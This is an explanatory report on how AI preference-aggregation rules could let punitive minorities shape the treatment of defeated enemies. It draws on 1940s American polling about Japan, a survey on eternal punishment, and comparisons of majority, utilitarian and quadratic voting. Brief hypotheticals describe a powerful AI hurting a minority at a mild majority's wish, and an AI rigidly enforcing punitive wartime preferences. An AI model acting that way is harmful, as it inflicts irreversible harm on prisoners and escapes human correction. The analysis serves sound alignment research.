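# How preference aggregation could let intensely punitive minorities shape an AI's treatment of former enemies

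## The question and the example used throughout

Preference aggregation is any procedure that turns many people's preferences into one decision, or into one objective for an AI system. Elections aggregate preferences, and so does much of the training of today's language models. The choice of procedure matters most when people disagree and the decision can seriously harm someone, such as when the winners of a war decide what to do with the losers. Some of the winners may want to forgive, others may want safeguards, and a few may want the losers to suffer. Would an AI that acts on everyone's combined preferences give those few more influence than votes and negotiations have given them? Which ways of combining preferences would give them less?

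Suppose a civil war has ended and the winning government holds a large number of people who fought for the other side or ran its offices. It asks an AI system to recommend a policy for them, or to go through the files and assign each person a treatment, and it tells the system to do what the public would want. The three available treatments are leniency (release with full rights), supervision (release with conditions such as regular reporting and a ban from public office), and punishment (long imprisonment in harsh conditions). Somebody still has to decide who belongs to "the public", whether the prisoners do, and what the system should do when members of the public want different things.

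Governments have sorted defeated populations on this scale before. A German law of March 1946 created five categories of people, from "Major Offenders" down to "Persons Exonerated", according to the AlliiertenMuseum, a Berlin museum on the Western Allies. German-run tribunals under American supervision ranked people by their answers to a 131-item questionnaire, and people could then contest their ranking with references and testimony, according to AICGS (2011), a research institute on German affairs. The Americans had handed the work over partly because of an immense backlog. By 1950 the tribunals in the American zone alone had held more than 950,000 hearings, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Preparing for Denazification Hearings*. A government with that many files and too few judges would have an obvious reason to try using an AI.

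The scenario is hypothetical, but several of its parts exist. After the 2016 peace agreement, Colombia made a system called Sisbén its main gateway to social assistance. Just Security's *Beyond the Battlefield* (2026) describes how the system's fourth version infers a household's poverty from sources such as credit histories and telecommunications data. People can appeal, though they see little of the criteria. Sisbén allocates welfare and does not judge former fighters, but it resembles the scenario because it uses an algorithm to classify a population after a conflict. CMI (2026), a Finnish peace-mediation organisation, reports that the United Nations has used an AI dialogue platform in more than 20 settings, including Libya and Yemen, to consult up to 1,000 people at a time and look for areas of agreement.

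AI is also used in transitional justice, the field of trials, amnesties, truth commissions and reparations. The research and advocacy organisation Impunity Watch (2025) mapped more than 40 such initiatives, many of which deal with evidence and remembrance. Bouchebel (2026), in *The room she kept ready, and the promises of AI*, judges that these tools still raise more questions than they deliver results for victims. Classification and consultation, the two halves of the scenario, are therefore already routine enough for someone to combine them, though none of these examples is an AI that decides the fate of prisoners.

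### Preferences and the rules that combine them

A preference here is a ranking of options. Someone who would choose supervision over punishment prefers supervision. Preference intensity is how much that person cares which of the two is chosen. Two people can rank the options the same way even if one cares little about the outcome and the other cares a great deal. Economists express intensity through utilities, which are numbers assigned to the options so that a larger gap between two numbers means a stronger preference.

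The electorate is the people whose preferences count. It may or may not include the former enemies, who are members or supporters of the losing side now in the winners' power. An aggregation rule is the formula or voting method that combines the electorate's preferences. A punitive minority is a group that makes up less than half of the electorate and wants much harsher treatment of former enemies than the rest do.

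Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) show how these terms apply to an AI in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. They treat the system as a function that takes a request and the stated preferences of everyone with a stake in the answer, and returns one outcome. When the request is fixed, this is what voting theorists call a social choice function, which takes voters' preferences and returns one candidate. The definition doesn't require the function to be fair. A function that always returns the first voter's favourite qualifies, as does one that always returns whatever the angriest voter wants. Bachmann and colleagues add that many current AI systems ignore public preferences altogether or offer no way to supply them.

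Developers nonetheless aggregate preferences every time they train a model on human judgments. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, relies heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people pick the better of two answers, and their picks are turned into a score that the model is trained to raise. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the method treats these people as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a single right answer. That assumption is reasonable for arithmetic but poor for the treatment of prisoners, because two people can fully understand the case and still want different things. Training will then favour one of them without anyone deciding that it should.

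Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) hold in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that any AI whose decisions affect more than one person faces a problem of social choice, which RLHF largely sidesteps. An and Du (2026) go further in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describing many machine-learning systems as already being social choice mechanisms, often ones that nobody has examined ethically.

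Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether better aggregation is the remedy. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, they argue that the preferences researchers elicit from people may be a poor guide to what is good for those people or to what is morally acceptable. They want an AI to follow standards that suit its role and that its stakeholders have negotiated and agreed on. If they are right, the government in the scenario erred by telling the system to do what the public would want, and no aggregation rule can fully correct that. Their proposal still leaves open who takes part in the negotiation, and the prisoners are no more assured of a part in it than of a vote.

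### What votes and bargains have done with a committed minority

AI can be compared with two historical baselines, one of which is the majority vote. Uruguay's military dictatorship ended in 1985, and an amnesty law then shielded officers from prosecution for human rights abuses. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 1989* recounts how victims, relatives of the disappeared and tens of thousands of other citizens spent two years forcing a referendum on the law. A majority of voters kept it. Opponents tried again in 2009, when they needed 50 percent of the vote and won about 48 percent, according to JURIST's *Uruguay voters reject referendum to end amnesty for dictator-era rights abuses* (2009).

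The opponents won a ballot after two years of campaigning, but each of them still had only one vote. The vote of a woman whose son had disappeared counted as much as that of a neighbour who had barely thought about the question. The case fits the scenario imperfectly, because the officers had not lost a war and asking for trials is very different from wanting people to suffer. But majority voting would give each member of a vengeful minority only one vote too. A vote also does not always settle the matter. Human Rights Watch, in *Uruguay* (2009), regretted the result of the second ballot but welcomed recent court rulings that moved towards accountability anyway.

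The other baseline is elite bargaining, in which leaders settle the aftermath of a conflict among themselves, with limited public control. South Africa's negotiators wrote a commitment to amnesty into the Interim Constitution of 1993, and Jenkins (2017) notes that it covered politically motivated crimes by people on all sides. *Law, memory and the legacy of apartheid* names the widow of Steve Biko, the brother of Griffiths Mxenge and the son of Fabian Ribeiro among the relatives of murdered activists who challenged the amnesty in court in 1996. They argued that it took away their right to have a court settle their claims, but the Constitutional Court unanimously ruled against them that July.

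The families had about as strong an interest in the outcome as anyone could, but this did not help them, because influence in a bargain comes from the power to hold up the deal and they had none. A bargain therefore offers no general protection against a punitive minority. If the leader of such a minority commands troops, or a party that the peace depends on, twenty percent of the population may get much of what it wants. Unlike a majority vote, which counts each vote equally however committed the voter is, a bargain ignores commitment only when the committed have no leverage.

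Political scientists have long worried about the first of these. Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory*, imagine two couples deciding how to spend an evening. Three of the four have mild preferences. The fourth, Mr Smith, is exhausted and badly wants them all to sit and chat. Kendall and Carey observe that some theorists would find it both fairer and more prudent to let him have his way. They quote the political theorist Robert Dahl, who doubted that anyone would defend majority rule in every case where a bare majority slightly prefers one option and a large minority desperately wants another. But according to an account of his book on adambrown.info, Dahl concluded that no constitutional or procedural device could solve the problem.

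Kendall and Carey reject the idea that a preference should prevail merely because it is intense. Their example suggests one reason. Mr Smith wants a quiet evening for himself, and his friends give up very little by letting him have it, whereas a citizen who badly wants prisoners to suffer wants something done to other people, who have no part in the decision.

### Three ways a punitive minority could gain weight

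An AI system does not have to follow either baseline. It can use far more information than a ballot records, including how strongly people feel and what they have written about the issue. This creates three ways a punitive minority could gain more influence than it would have in a vote.

The most direct way an intensely punitive minority could shape the outcome is if the system counts intensity. Designers have decent motives for counting it. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that a system making many decisions over time should ideally take intensity into account, to give priority to the people most affected by a particular outcome. But intensity is hard to measure. Kendall and Carey doubted that polls asking people whether they agree "strongly" or "mildly" capture it in any politically useful sense, and a system that relies on such reports has no simple way to tell deep feeling from a habit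 of ticking the end of the scale.

Deference to victims' groups is a second route by which a punitive minority could gain influence. Impunity Watch calls for victim-centred principles to guide AI in transitional justice, and how the South African families fared makes the case for them easy to see. But victims and punitive citizens are different groups. They may overlap heavily in one country and hardly at all in another, so deferring to victims could just as well produce leniency. A punitive minority gains by this route only if it can speak for the victims or if the system mistakes it for them. The usual argument for giving victims extra weight is that the matter affects them more than others. By the same argument, the prisoners also have a claim to extra weight, because they stand to lose years of their lives.

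Finally, a system may respond most to whoever speaks up most, even if nobody chose that design. Halpern and colleagues note that a small subset of people supplies the comparisons behind a reward model, the scoring function that RLHF uses. A consultation with 1,000 places includes only the people who take them. Where participation is voluntary, those who care most are likely to take part more often and say more. The intensity of their preferences then affects the result, even though the rule officially gives everyone the same weight.

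### The example electorate

This report compares aggregation rules by applying them to the same invented population. It has 100 citizens of the winning side and 30 former enemies, whose preferences count in only some of the calculations. American polls on Japan from the 1940s and a recent survey on eternal punishment suggested the proportions among the citizens, but the utilities are made up.

| Group | Number | Ranking | Utility of leniency | Utility of supervision | Utility of punishment |
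|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens who favour leniency | 40 | leniency > supervision > punishment | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Citizens who favour supervision | 40 | supervision > leniency > punishment | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Punishers | 20 | punishment > supervision > leniency | 0 | 1 | k |
| Former enemies | 30 | leniency > supervision > punishment | 10 | 9 | 0 |

The parameter k is how much the punishers value punishment. At k = 2 they care about their favourite option as much as the other citizens care about theirs, and at larger values they care more. For the former enemies, the gap between leniency and supervision is only 1, while the gap between supervision and punishment is 9. Comparing these numbers across people requires the strong assumption that one person's unit of utility equals another's. Majority rule does not need this assumption because it uses only the rankings.

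If each of the 100 citizens voted only for a favourite, leniency and supervision would tie at 40 votes each. Supervision wins if citizens instead vote on the options in pairs. It beats leniency by 60 to 40, because the 20 punishers like leniency least and so side with the 40 citizens whose first choice is supervision. It also beats punishment, by 80 to 20.

The 20 punishers' votes tip the result away from leniency, because the other 80 citizens split evenly between leniency and supervision. One punisher would have been enough to break the tie, and the other nineteen only widen the margin. But the punishers cannot get punishment. They would need 81 votes to beat 80 opponents, which is 61 more than they have. Stronger feeling does not give them more votes, so the result is the same whether k is 2 or 2,000.

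If the 30 former enemies also vote, leniency beats supervision by 70 to 60 and punishment by 110 to 20. Leniency would still have won if only 21 of them had voted. Majority rule gives no weight to how strongly the former enemies feel, just as it gives none to how strongly the punishers do. The former enemies' mild preference for leniency over supervision decides the outcome, and their dread of punishment counts no more than anyone else's distaste for it.

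Changing who can vote has therefore changed the winner, even though every citizen's preferences stayed the same, so it matters who decides who can vote. Bachmann and colleagues want a democratic process, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers, to settle questions about how much weight each group gets. A council might be persuaded to include the former enemies, but a plain vote among the citizens would probably exclude them. The 60 citizens who prefer supervision to leniency can work out that they would lose if 30 more voters were added, and they have enough votes to keep those voters out.

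## American opinion on Japan in the 1940s and a recent survey on eternal punishment

In the example electorate, the punishers have 20 of the 100 votes. That share comes from a survey in February 1944, eighteen months before the war with Japan ended. The National Opinion Research Center (NORC) at the University of Denver asked Americans how they would treat "the people who live in Japan" after the war. Forty percent suggested lenient treatment, 49 percent strict supervision and 20 percent something more severe. About half of the severe group wanted harsh punishment, such as forced labour, and the other half wanted to annihilate the Japanese.

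People answered in their own words and could make more than one suggestion, so the three shares add up to 109 percent even without the undecided. Some of those who asked for severity may also have asked for supervision, so the group that wanted only severity may have been smaller than 20 percent. The example electorate removes the overlap by giving each citizen a single ranking, which leaves 40 citizens who put supervision first instead of 49. The punishers' second choice is an assumption, since NORC did not ask for one. The punishment in the example, long imprisonment in harsh conditions, is also milder than what many of these people had in mind and would not have satisfied those who wanted the Japanese dead.

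NORC grouped very different wishes under one heading. Its examples of severity include a farm labourer in Utah who wanted to keep the Japanese as prisoners until the countries they had fought had recovered, alongside people who wanted to kill every man, woman and child. One person in the supervision group added that it would be wonderful to hear that Mount Fuji had erupted and destroyed the whole island. A woman in Georgia who wanted to separate Japanese children from their parents appears among the lenient, apparently because she was thinking of re-education. An AI that reads what people write would have to draw the same boundaries, and moving one of them would change the size of the punitive minority even if nobody had changed their mind.

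The results also depended on who was surveyed. People who had been to college were less likely than others to ask for extreme severity. Among Black respondents, 53 percent recommended friendly treatment, compared with 38 percent of white respondents. Most Black Southerners could not vote that year, but NORC's survey included them, so it found slightly more support for friendly treatment than an election would have.

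### How the answers changed with the enemy and the wording

In the same survey, NORC asked how people would treat the Germans. Sixty-five percent suggested leniency, 42 percent supervision and only 8 percent severity, again with some people giving several answers. Among the same respondents, the punitive minority was two and a half times as large for Japan as for Germany.

Racial hatred was plainly part of the reason. One respondent who wanted extermination called the Japanese unfit to live with white people, and an AI that only combined these answers would have counted hers like any other. Americans may also have been more lenient toward the Germans because they didn't know how many people the Germans had killed. When Gallup asked in late 1944 about stories of mass murder in German concentration camps, 76 percent of Americans believed them, but the most common guess at the number of dead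 was 100,000 or fewer.

Soldiers were harsher than civilians, but those who had fought the Japanese were less likely to want to wipe them out than those who had fought in Europe. In July 1944 the War Department reported a survey of infantrymen who had seen combat. Among those in the Pacific, 42 percent wanted to wipe out the whole Japanese nation and 47 percent wanted to punish only its leaders. Among those in Europe, a majority wanted to wipe out the nation. The soldiers seem to have chosen from a short list that did not include supervision, which probably raised the figures for both groups but would not explain the difference between them. Soldiers are not the same as victims, and Colombia's peace vote is better evidence on whether victims want harsher punishment than other people do.

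In November 1944 Gallup asked what should be done with "Japan as a country after the war". Thirteen percent of Americans wanted to kill all Japanese still alive when the war ended. Another 33 percent wanted to destroy Japan as a political entity or divide it into small states, and only 8 percent emphasized rehabilitation.

The poll often appears with a slightly different date and description. In his book *How Wars End*, quoted in Angry Asian Man's *because that would be monstrous* (2011), Gideon Rose dates it to December 1944 and says that the comparable question on Germany did not include killing everyone as an option. NORC, which compiled the results less than two years after the poll, dates it to November. It also gives the same wording for both countries and a category for miscellaneous answers, which suggests that people answered in their own words rather than choosing from a list. If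 so, about one American in eight proposed killing the entire Japanese population without being prompted.

In all, 46 percent gave Gallup an answer that counted as extremely severe, compared with 20 percent in NORC's February poll. NORC thought the wording explained the difference, because people tended to be harsher about "Japan" than about "the Japanese people", but it noted that many new reports of Japanese atrocities had come out between the two polls. The German figures support the wording explanation. The severe share for Germany was also 26 points higher in Gallup's question about the country (34 percent) than in NORC's question about the people (8 percent). News of Japanese atrocities can hardly explain that gap, though news from the German camps might explain some of it.

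The 46 percent is a poor measure of how many people wanted the Japanese to suffer. Most of those people wanted to abolish or divide the Japanese state, which an occupying power can do while feeding the inhabitants and leaving them free. Thirteen percent wanted to kill all the Japanese, not far above the roughly 10 percent of the public who had called for annihilation in February.

About a month after Japan surrendered, NORC asked Americans whether they personally wanted to "get even" with the Japanese, or how else they felt. Only 17 percent expressed a definite desire for revenge, even though the wording of the question practically suggested that answer. Another 19 percent were bitter or distrustful and wanted punishment but did not mention vengeance, and 13 percent showed concern for the welfare of the Japanese people.

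Excluding the soldiers, roughly a tenth to a fifth of the American public wanted ordinary Japanese to die or suffer. These figures are rough, and the usual margins of error do not strictly apply, because NORC's interviewers filled quotas by sex, age and standard of living instead of drawing names at random.

### The Emperor and the punitive majority

Officials in Washington and General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the occupation of Japan, set its policy without a public vote. The policy came closest to what the supervision group had asked for in 1944, and it made no concession to the 13 percent who had wanted to kill the survivors.

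But a majority took a punitive view of Emperor Hirohito. In February 1945, the Iowa Poll asked people in that state to choose his fate from a list. Sixty-nine percent wanted him tried as a war criminal, 9 percent wanted him executed, and 3 percent would have left him at the head of the government. In Minnesota that April, 86 percent thought he should be punished for Japan's war guilt and 4 percent thought he should not. When Gallup asked a national sample an open question that spring, 33 percent said to execute him, 17 percent to let a court decide, and 11 percent to imprison him for life. Only 54 percent of that sample could name him.

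When Japan's government offered to surrender in August 1945, it asked to keep the throne. The Allies let Hirohito stay and never put him on trial, and he remained emperor until his death in 1989. In September 1945, NORC asked Americans whether it had been a good idea to agree to let the Japanese keep their Emperor. Forty-eight percent said it had, 32 percent said it had not, and the rest were undecided.

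The questions were too different to show that the public forgave Hirohito within a few weeks. The September question was about an agreement that had come with the end of the war, and a person could welcome that agreement and still want him tried later. The answers do show that leaders could set aside a very large punitive majority without provoking another majority against the decision.

Elite bargaining protected Hirohito because Japan's government, unlike the families of murdered activists in South Africa, could still hold up a deal by continuing to fight. A majority vote in the spring of 1945 would very likely have sent Hirohito to trial, and perhaps to his execution. Majority rule protects former enemies from a punitive minority, as in the example electorate, but it doesn't protect someone most voters want punished. A hated leader is far more likely to be in that position than an ordinary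 prisoner. In November 1944, Gallup found that 88 percent of Americans wanted to punish Japan's military leaders, and only 4 percent suggested anything as mild as treating them justly or under international law.

People who knew Japan took a different view from the public. In June 1945 Columbia University's Bureau of Applied Social Research polled 57 specialists by mail, most of whom had lived there. Only 10 percent wanted the Allies to abolish the throne themselves. Thirty percent wanted to leave the matter entirely to the Japanese, and 46 percent wanted the Allies to press the Japanese to abolish the throne or drastically cut the Emperor's powers. Many feared that abolition by foreigners would strengthen loyalty to the throne. The question was about the institution, so the answers do not show how many of the specialists wanted Hirohito himself put on trial.

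The public seemed content to leave such decisions to someone else. In September 1945, 54 percent of Americans wanted MacArthur to decide what to do with Japan, while 17 percent preferred Washington and 19 percent wanted both to have a say. That autumn, 61 percent told Gallup that American treatment of the Japanese was not tough enough, and 60 percent said the United States should go on ruling Japan as it was, without an Allied council. Many people must have thought the policy too soft and still wanted MacArthur to go on making it.

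### How opinion changed after the surrender

Two weeks after Japan surrendered, 68 percent of Americans told NORC that the Allied programme for Japan was not hard enough. Twenty-one percent said it was about right, and 1 percent said it was too hard. By June 1946 Gallup found that 60 percent believed the United States had done a good job of occupying Japan, 15 percent a fair job and 4 percent a poor one. NORC presented this change as one of the most significant of the period.

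Part of the shift comes from the change of question from "Is it tough enough?" to "Has it gone well?" The first prompts people to compare a policy with their anger and the second to judge its results, so a person can find an occupation both too gentle and competently run. *Fortune* magazine's December 1945 poll suggests that many people did. Sixty-one percent agreed that the way the Americans were running civilian affairs in Japan was the only way to handle the situation so far, and only 27 percent thought the Japanese had too much influence.

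Questions that NORC repeated in the same words are better evidence. In July 1945, 56 percent of people with an opinion believed that the Japanese would always want to go to war to make themselves as powerful as possible. The figure fell to 49 percent by November and 37 percent by May 1946. Opinion on blame for wartime cruelties changed even faster. In July 1945, 57 percent put at least some of the blame on the Japanese people, but by September a clear majority blamed only the military leaders.

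Some attitudes did not soften. The share of Americans who would send food to starving Japanese as a gift was 30 percent in both January 1943 and March 1946. The share who would sell them food rose from 34 to 46 percent, as fewer people wanted to send none at all. Opinion of the Germans hardened as the war went on, with the share who thought them incurably warlike rising from 22 percent in June 1943 to 41 percent in July 1945. Time alone evidently does not make people kinder to an enemy. In Japan's case, the end of the fighting and the course of the occupation seem to have mattered more. Gallup's respondents explained their approval by citing MacArthur's leadership, the lack of trouble, and signs of democracy such as Japanese women voting.

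Hostility faded much further over the following decades, but later rose again. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Sunday in December*, 34 percent of Americans felt friendly towards Japan in 1949 and 29 percent felt unfriendly. The friendly share rose to 51 percent by 1951, and by 1985, 87 percent had a favourable opinion and only 8 percent an unfavourable one. In 1991, without another war, the unfavourable share was back up to 30 percent, about the same as the unfriendly share in 1949.

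These figures describe the public as a whole. The questions NORC repeated were about the character of the Japanese, blame and food, so the answers cannot show whether the people who had wanted every Japanese person dead changed their minds. The average could have moved as it did if the large middle group became less punitive and the most punitive tenth did not change their views at all.

### An objective fixed in wartime

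Leaders can change course when the public mood changes, or wait for it to change. An AI whose objective comes from preferences collected on a certain date will keep applying them until somebody collects new ones. Suppose the American government had used such a system in 1944 to decide how to treat Japan.

The result would have depended heavily on the month and the question. If a designer had set an AI's objective to the most common type of answer, the objective would have been strict supervision using NORC's poll of February 1944. It would have been extreme severity using Gallup's poll that November, in which 46 percent gave answers of that type. Within that group, more people supported breaking up Japan than killing its people. A designer who overlooked this might have given the system "extreme severity" as the will of the public and left it to work out what that meant.

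An AI whose objective was fixed to American opinion in the spring of 1945 would have put the Emperor on trial. It would also have denied the Japanese a free election, since 47 percent of Americans opposed allowing one and 42 percent were in favour. A year later Japanese women voted, and Americans cited this as a reason to think the occupation was going well. The AI would have prevented that vote, which was one of the things that helped change American opinion, and would have gone on enforcing the views of 1945.

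This is worse than the ordinary problem of old data because the policy itself affects later opinion. Public approval in 1946 was partly a response to a calm and fairly generous occupation. Had the occupiers starved the country or hanged the Emperor, there might have been revolts and reprisals, which Americans might have taken as proof that the Japanese were incurably warlike. A new poll would then have confirmed the objective that had produced those opinions.

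Surveying people again every year would remedy some of this. If the public became less punitive, the government could lift a prisoner's supervision conditions or return a country's factories. But it could not reverse an execution or give back ten years spent in prison. The date on which preferences are collected therefore matters most for the punishments that are hardest to undo, which are also the ones a punitive minority is most likely to want.

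An older objective can be kinder than a newer one. An objective for Germany fixed in June 1943 would have reflected a kinder opinion of the Germans than one fixed two years later, after most of the evidence about the camps had come out. Some of the later harshness was a reasonable response to that evidence. A designer who waits for tempers to cool is betting that the public will learn little in the meantime that ought to make it angrier.

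### A survey on eternal punishment

Polls from the 1940s recorded how people felt about particular enemies in a particular war. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, David Althaus and his co-authors report a survey of how many people endorse extreme punishment in general. They surveyed 3,082 adults online in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and kept the answers of the 1,084 who passed attention checks, did not admit to answering dishonestly, and met other quality criteria. Excluding nearly two-thirds of a sample could easily distort the results, but the main figures changed little when the researchers included everyone.

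Participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale, where five or more counted as agreement. The first was that if hell did not exist, people should create it so that all evil people would suffer extremely forever. The second was that the participant would personally create a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever, given the chance. The third was that the world should have such a system.

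Because many people contradicted themselves from one question to the next, Althaus and his co-authors counted participants as "consistent and concerning" only if they agreed with a statement and also gave certain answers to two other questions. The first asked how long the most evil people should feel extreme, unbearable pain, and participants had to choose "Forever" from options that started at "Not at all" and included millions of years. The second asked what proportion of all the people in the world deserve unbearable pain forever, and participants had to answer at least 1 percent. That is about 80 million people, so anyone thinking only of Hitler and a few others like him would not have qualified.

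| Statement | United States, United Kingdom and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if it does not exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| I would create a system of eternal pain | 7–11% | 16–23% |
| The world should have a system of eternal pain | 8–11% | 19–24% |

Religion does not explain how the countries divide. Pakistan, which is mostly Muslim, is in the same group as the mostly Christian United States and the largely non-religious United Kingdom. China, where most people are atheist or agnostic, is in the same group as Saudi Arabia and Turkey. When asked what proportion of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, more than half of all participants said at least 1 percent, and a quarter of them said 7 percent or more.

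People who wanted to create hell also tended to score higher on a short test of sadism (a correlation of 0.25) and on several items measuring ideological fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37). A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rise together, and 0 that they have no such relation. These correlations are unlikely to be due to chance in a sample of this size, but they are modest. Even the highest accounts for less than 15 percent of the variation, so sadism and fanaticism, at least as these tests measure them, leave most of the difference between people who want a hell and people who don't unexplained.

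Althaus and colleagues give several reasons for caution. Answers to complicated, abstract hypotheticals are notoriously unreliable, and the researchers hope participants would not act on theirs. The samples did not represent the national populations, and translation may have altered the meaning of the questions. People who take online surveys for money often click through quickly. Agreement with single statements was much higher than the combined figures, especially in the non-Western samples, which may be a sign of careless answering. The results still worry the researchers and are hard to dismiss altogether, because someone clicking at random would seldom pass all three tests.

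The recent survey's American range of 11 to 14 percent includes Gallup's 13 percent from 1944, but little follows from this. Gallup asked about a named people in the middle of a war, while the newer survey let participants imagine whomever they considered evil, and most were probably not picturing a defeated army's clerks and conscripts. The newer survey does give some reason to think that a punitive minority can exist without a war. How many of its members would say former enemies deserve eternal punishment is a separate question. Althaus and colleagues argue that fanatics consider a very broad group deserving, sometimes including everyone who disagrees with them.

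Althaus and colleagues also doubt that further thought would soften such people much. Under some proposals, an AI would follow what people would want if they knew more and were closer to the person they wish to be. Althaus and colleagues reply that many fanatics wish to be more devout and unwavering, and care more about seeing their beliefs vindicated than about testing them. Their considered wishes might therefore be just as harsh. The survey did not test this argument, because it questioned people only once. If the argument is right, waiting for anger to fade would make the broad public less punitive, as it did after 1945, but would do little to change the committed minority.

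### What agreement leaves out

All these figures count people who agreed with something or suggested it. They don't measure how strongly people held those preferences or what they would give up to get their way. Even a seven-point scale doesn't measure this intensity, because someone can agree completely that a monster should suffer forever and never think about it again.

NORC's surveys on Japan illustrate the gap between demanding payment and being willing to accept it. In the summer of 1945, 79 percent of Americans thought the United States should try to make the people of Japan pay for the cost of the war. NORC then asked what people would do if Japan could pay only in goods, and the goods sold for less than similar American ones. Only 21 percent were willing to accept them, and 68 percent were not. Most of those who explained their refusal feared for American jobs and living standards.

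Support for helping Japan shrank in the same way. About a third of Americans were either willing to help Japan restart its peacetime industries or undecided about it. When NORC asked this group whether they would accept several more years of rationing to help, over half said no. So punitive people are not the only ones who back down when their views would require a personal sacrifice.

A harsh answer to one question also does not guarantee a harsh answer to the next. According to NORC, 31 percent of the Americans who wanted severe treatment for the German people also wanted the United States to help Germany get its peacetime industries going again. Some of them may have reasoned that a working Germany could pay for the damage, and others had perhaps not connected the two questions. A system that assumed everyone who wanted severe treatment also opposed helping German industry would have been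 wrong about nearly a third of them.

To learn how strongly the punishers feel, someone would have to offer them a choice in which they could lose something. Such a choice can define k in the example electorate, where a punisher gets 0 from leniency, 1 from supervision and k from punishment. Suppose she can choose either supervision for certain or a gamble in which the government chooses punishment with probability p and leniency otherwise. The gamble is worth p × k to her on average, so the two offers are equally good when p = 1/k. If k is 2, she will not gamble unless the chance of punishment is at least one in two. If k is 20, a one-in-twenty chance is enough, even though the prisoners would probably go free.

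Neither the wartime polls nor the recent survey included a question of this kind. They support an estimate of 10 to 20 percent for the size of a punitive minority, with higher figures in some countries, but no estimate of k. Even a perfect answer to the gamble would not show how a punisher's wish for punishment compares with a prisoner's dread of it. A rule that adds up how strongly people feel needs that comparison too.

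## Rules that add up how strongly people feel

The simplest rule that counts preference intensity is the utilitarian sum, which adds up everyone's utilities for each option and picks the option with the largest total. In the example electorate, leniency gets 80 from the citizens who favour it, 40 from those who favour supervision and nothing from the punishers. Supervision gets 40, 80 and 20 from the same three groups. Punishment gets 20k, all of it from the punishers.

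| | The 100 citizens | The 100 citizens and 30 former enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Total for leniency | 120 | 420 |
| Total for supervision | 140 | 410 |
| Total for punishment | 20k | 20k |
| Punishment wins if | k is more than 7 | k is more than 21 |

Under majority rule, the punishers could not win however strongly they felt, but under a rule that adds up strength of feeling, they win among the citizens once k passes 7. At that point, each punisher would give up guaranteed supervision for a one-in-seven chance of punishment.

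The punishers don't all need to feel this strongly. If 19 of them have a k of 2 and the twentieth has a k of more than 102, punishment still wins, and one person has decided the outcome for everybody. Philosophers call such a person a utility monster.

Counting the former enemies raises the threshold from 7 to 21, because the sum then includes all of their dread of punishment, at 9 or 10 points each. A government that counted only 20 of the 30 would get a tie between leniency and supervision at 320, and a threshold of 16. So the sum protects prisoners in proportion to the number it includes and the estimated suffering of each, but it sets no limit on what they may have to endure. At a k of 22, thirty people go to prison in harsh conditions because twenty others badly want them there, unless the designers have told the system to disregard hostile wishes.

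Rules that ignore intensity can let a nearly indifferent majority do serious harm to everyone else. Thomas Cederborg, who analyses what would follow if developers succeeded in giving a powerful AI a particular goal, gives an example in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*. He imagines a majority of 51 percent who agree about everything and think it would be mildly nice if the AI hurt the other 49 percent as much as possible. An AI that always picks the option that beats every other in a pairwise vote would hurt them. In ordinary politics, a majority that barely cared would drop the idea because persecuting half the country risks a civil war, but a sufficiently powerful AI would remove that risk. The utilitarian sum would spare the 49 percent, since their suffering would far outweigh the majority's slight pleasure. Designers who stop counting intensity in order to weaken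 a punitive minority therefore lose this protection.

### Budgets of votes

The sum also depends on people reporting their own utilities, which they have good reason to exaggerate. Eric Posner, a law professor, and Glen Weyl, an economist, point out that a person willing to pay $10 for a public project might as well say $100. Their paper *Voting Squared* (2015) describes an early version of the problem in Sparta, where assemblies voted by shouting and officials shut in a nearby house judged how loud each shout was. A determined minority could drown out a lukewarm majority, and voters gave up nothing by shouting.

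One remedy is to make people give up something they could use elsewhere in exchange for influence. Suppose each citizen has 100 credits to spend on ten issues, one of which is whether to punish the prisoners. The 20 punishers spend all their credits on that issue. The other 80 citizens care about all ten issues and put 10 credits on each.

Suppose 20 people who want punishment each spend 100 credits on the issue, and 80 people who oppose it each spend 10. If each credit counts as one vote, punishment wins by 2,000 votes to 800. Under quadratic voting, casting n votes on an issue takes n² credits, so 100 credits give each punisher 10 votes, and 10 credits give each opponent about 3.16. Punishment then loses by 200 votes to about 253.

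Under the quadratic rule, a voter who concentrates on one issue gives up more votes elsewhere than she gains. A punisher who puts all her credits on the prisoners gains about 7 votes there, compared with spreading them evenly, and loses about 28 across the other nine issues. If each credit gave her one vote, she would gain 90 and lose 90. The budget also limits her to 10 votes on any one issue, however large her k is, whereas the utilitarian sum has no cap.

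Quadratic voting would still have let 25 punishers win, by 250 votes to 237. Under the linear rule, which gives one vote per credit, ten would have been enough. The polls and the survey on eternal punishment put punitive minorities at roughly 10 to 25 percent. At that size, the linear rule would let many of them win, and the quadratic rule would stop most but perhaps not all.

A longer ballot also helps the punishers. On a ballot of 16 issues, the 80 other citizens would have only 6.25 credits for each issue, enough to buy 2.5 votes, and the two sides would tie at 200. On a ballot of 17 issues, the punishers would win. An official could add the seven issues needed with harmless questions about parks and street lighting. The other citizens could prevent this if each moved less than half a credit to the question about the prisoners, but they would have to notice the danger. Posner and Weyl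 recognise a related weakness, that an extreme voter can buy enough votes to win when everyone else is so sure of the outcome that they hardly bother to vote.

If the 30 former enemies also have budgets, they will surely spend all their credits on staying out of prison. Punishment then loses by 3,800 votes to 2,000 when each credit buys one vote, and by 553 to 200 under quadratic voting. Under both rules, the former enemies' votes alone outnumber the punishers'.

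### Why the price is a square

The square comes from working out how many votes a self-interested voter would buy. Suppose she thinks each extra vote raises her side's chance of winning by p, and winning is worth w to her. Then v votes are worth p × w × v on average, and they cost v². She keeps buying until one more vote would cost as much as it is worth, which happens when 2v = p × w, so she buys p × w / 2 votes. If everyone has the same p, someone who cares twice as much buys twice as many votes, and the side with more at stake in total wins.

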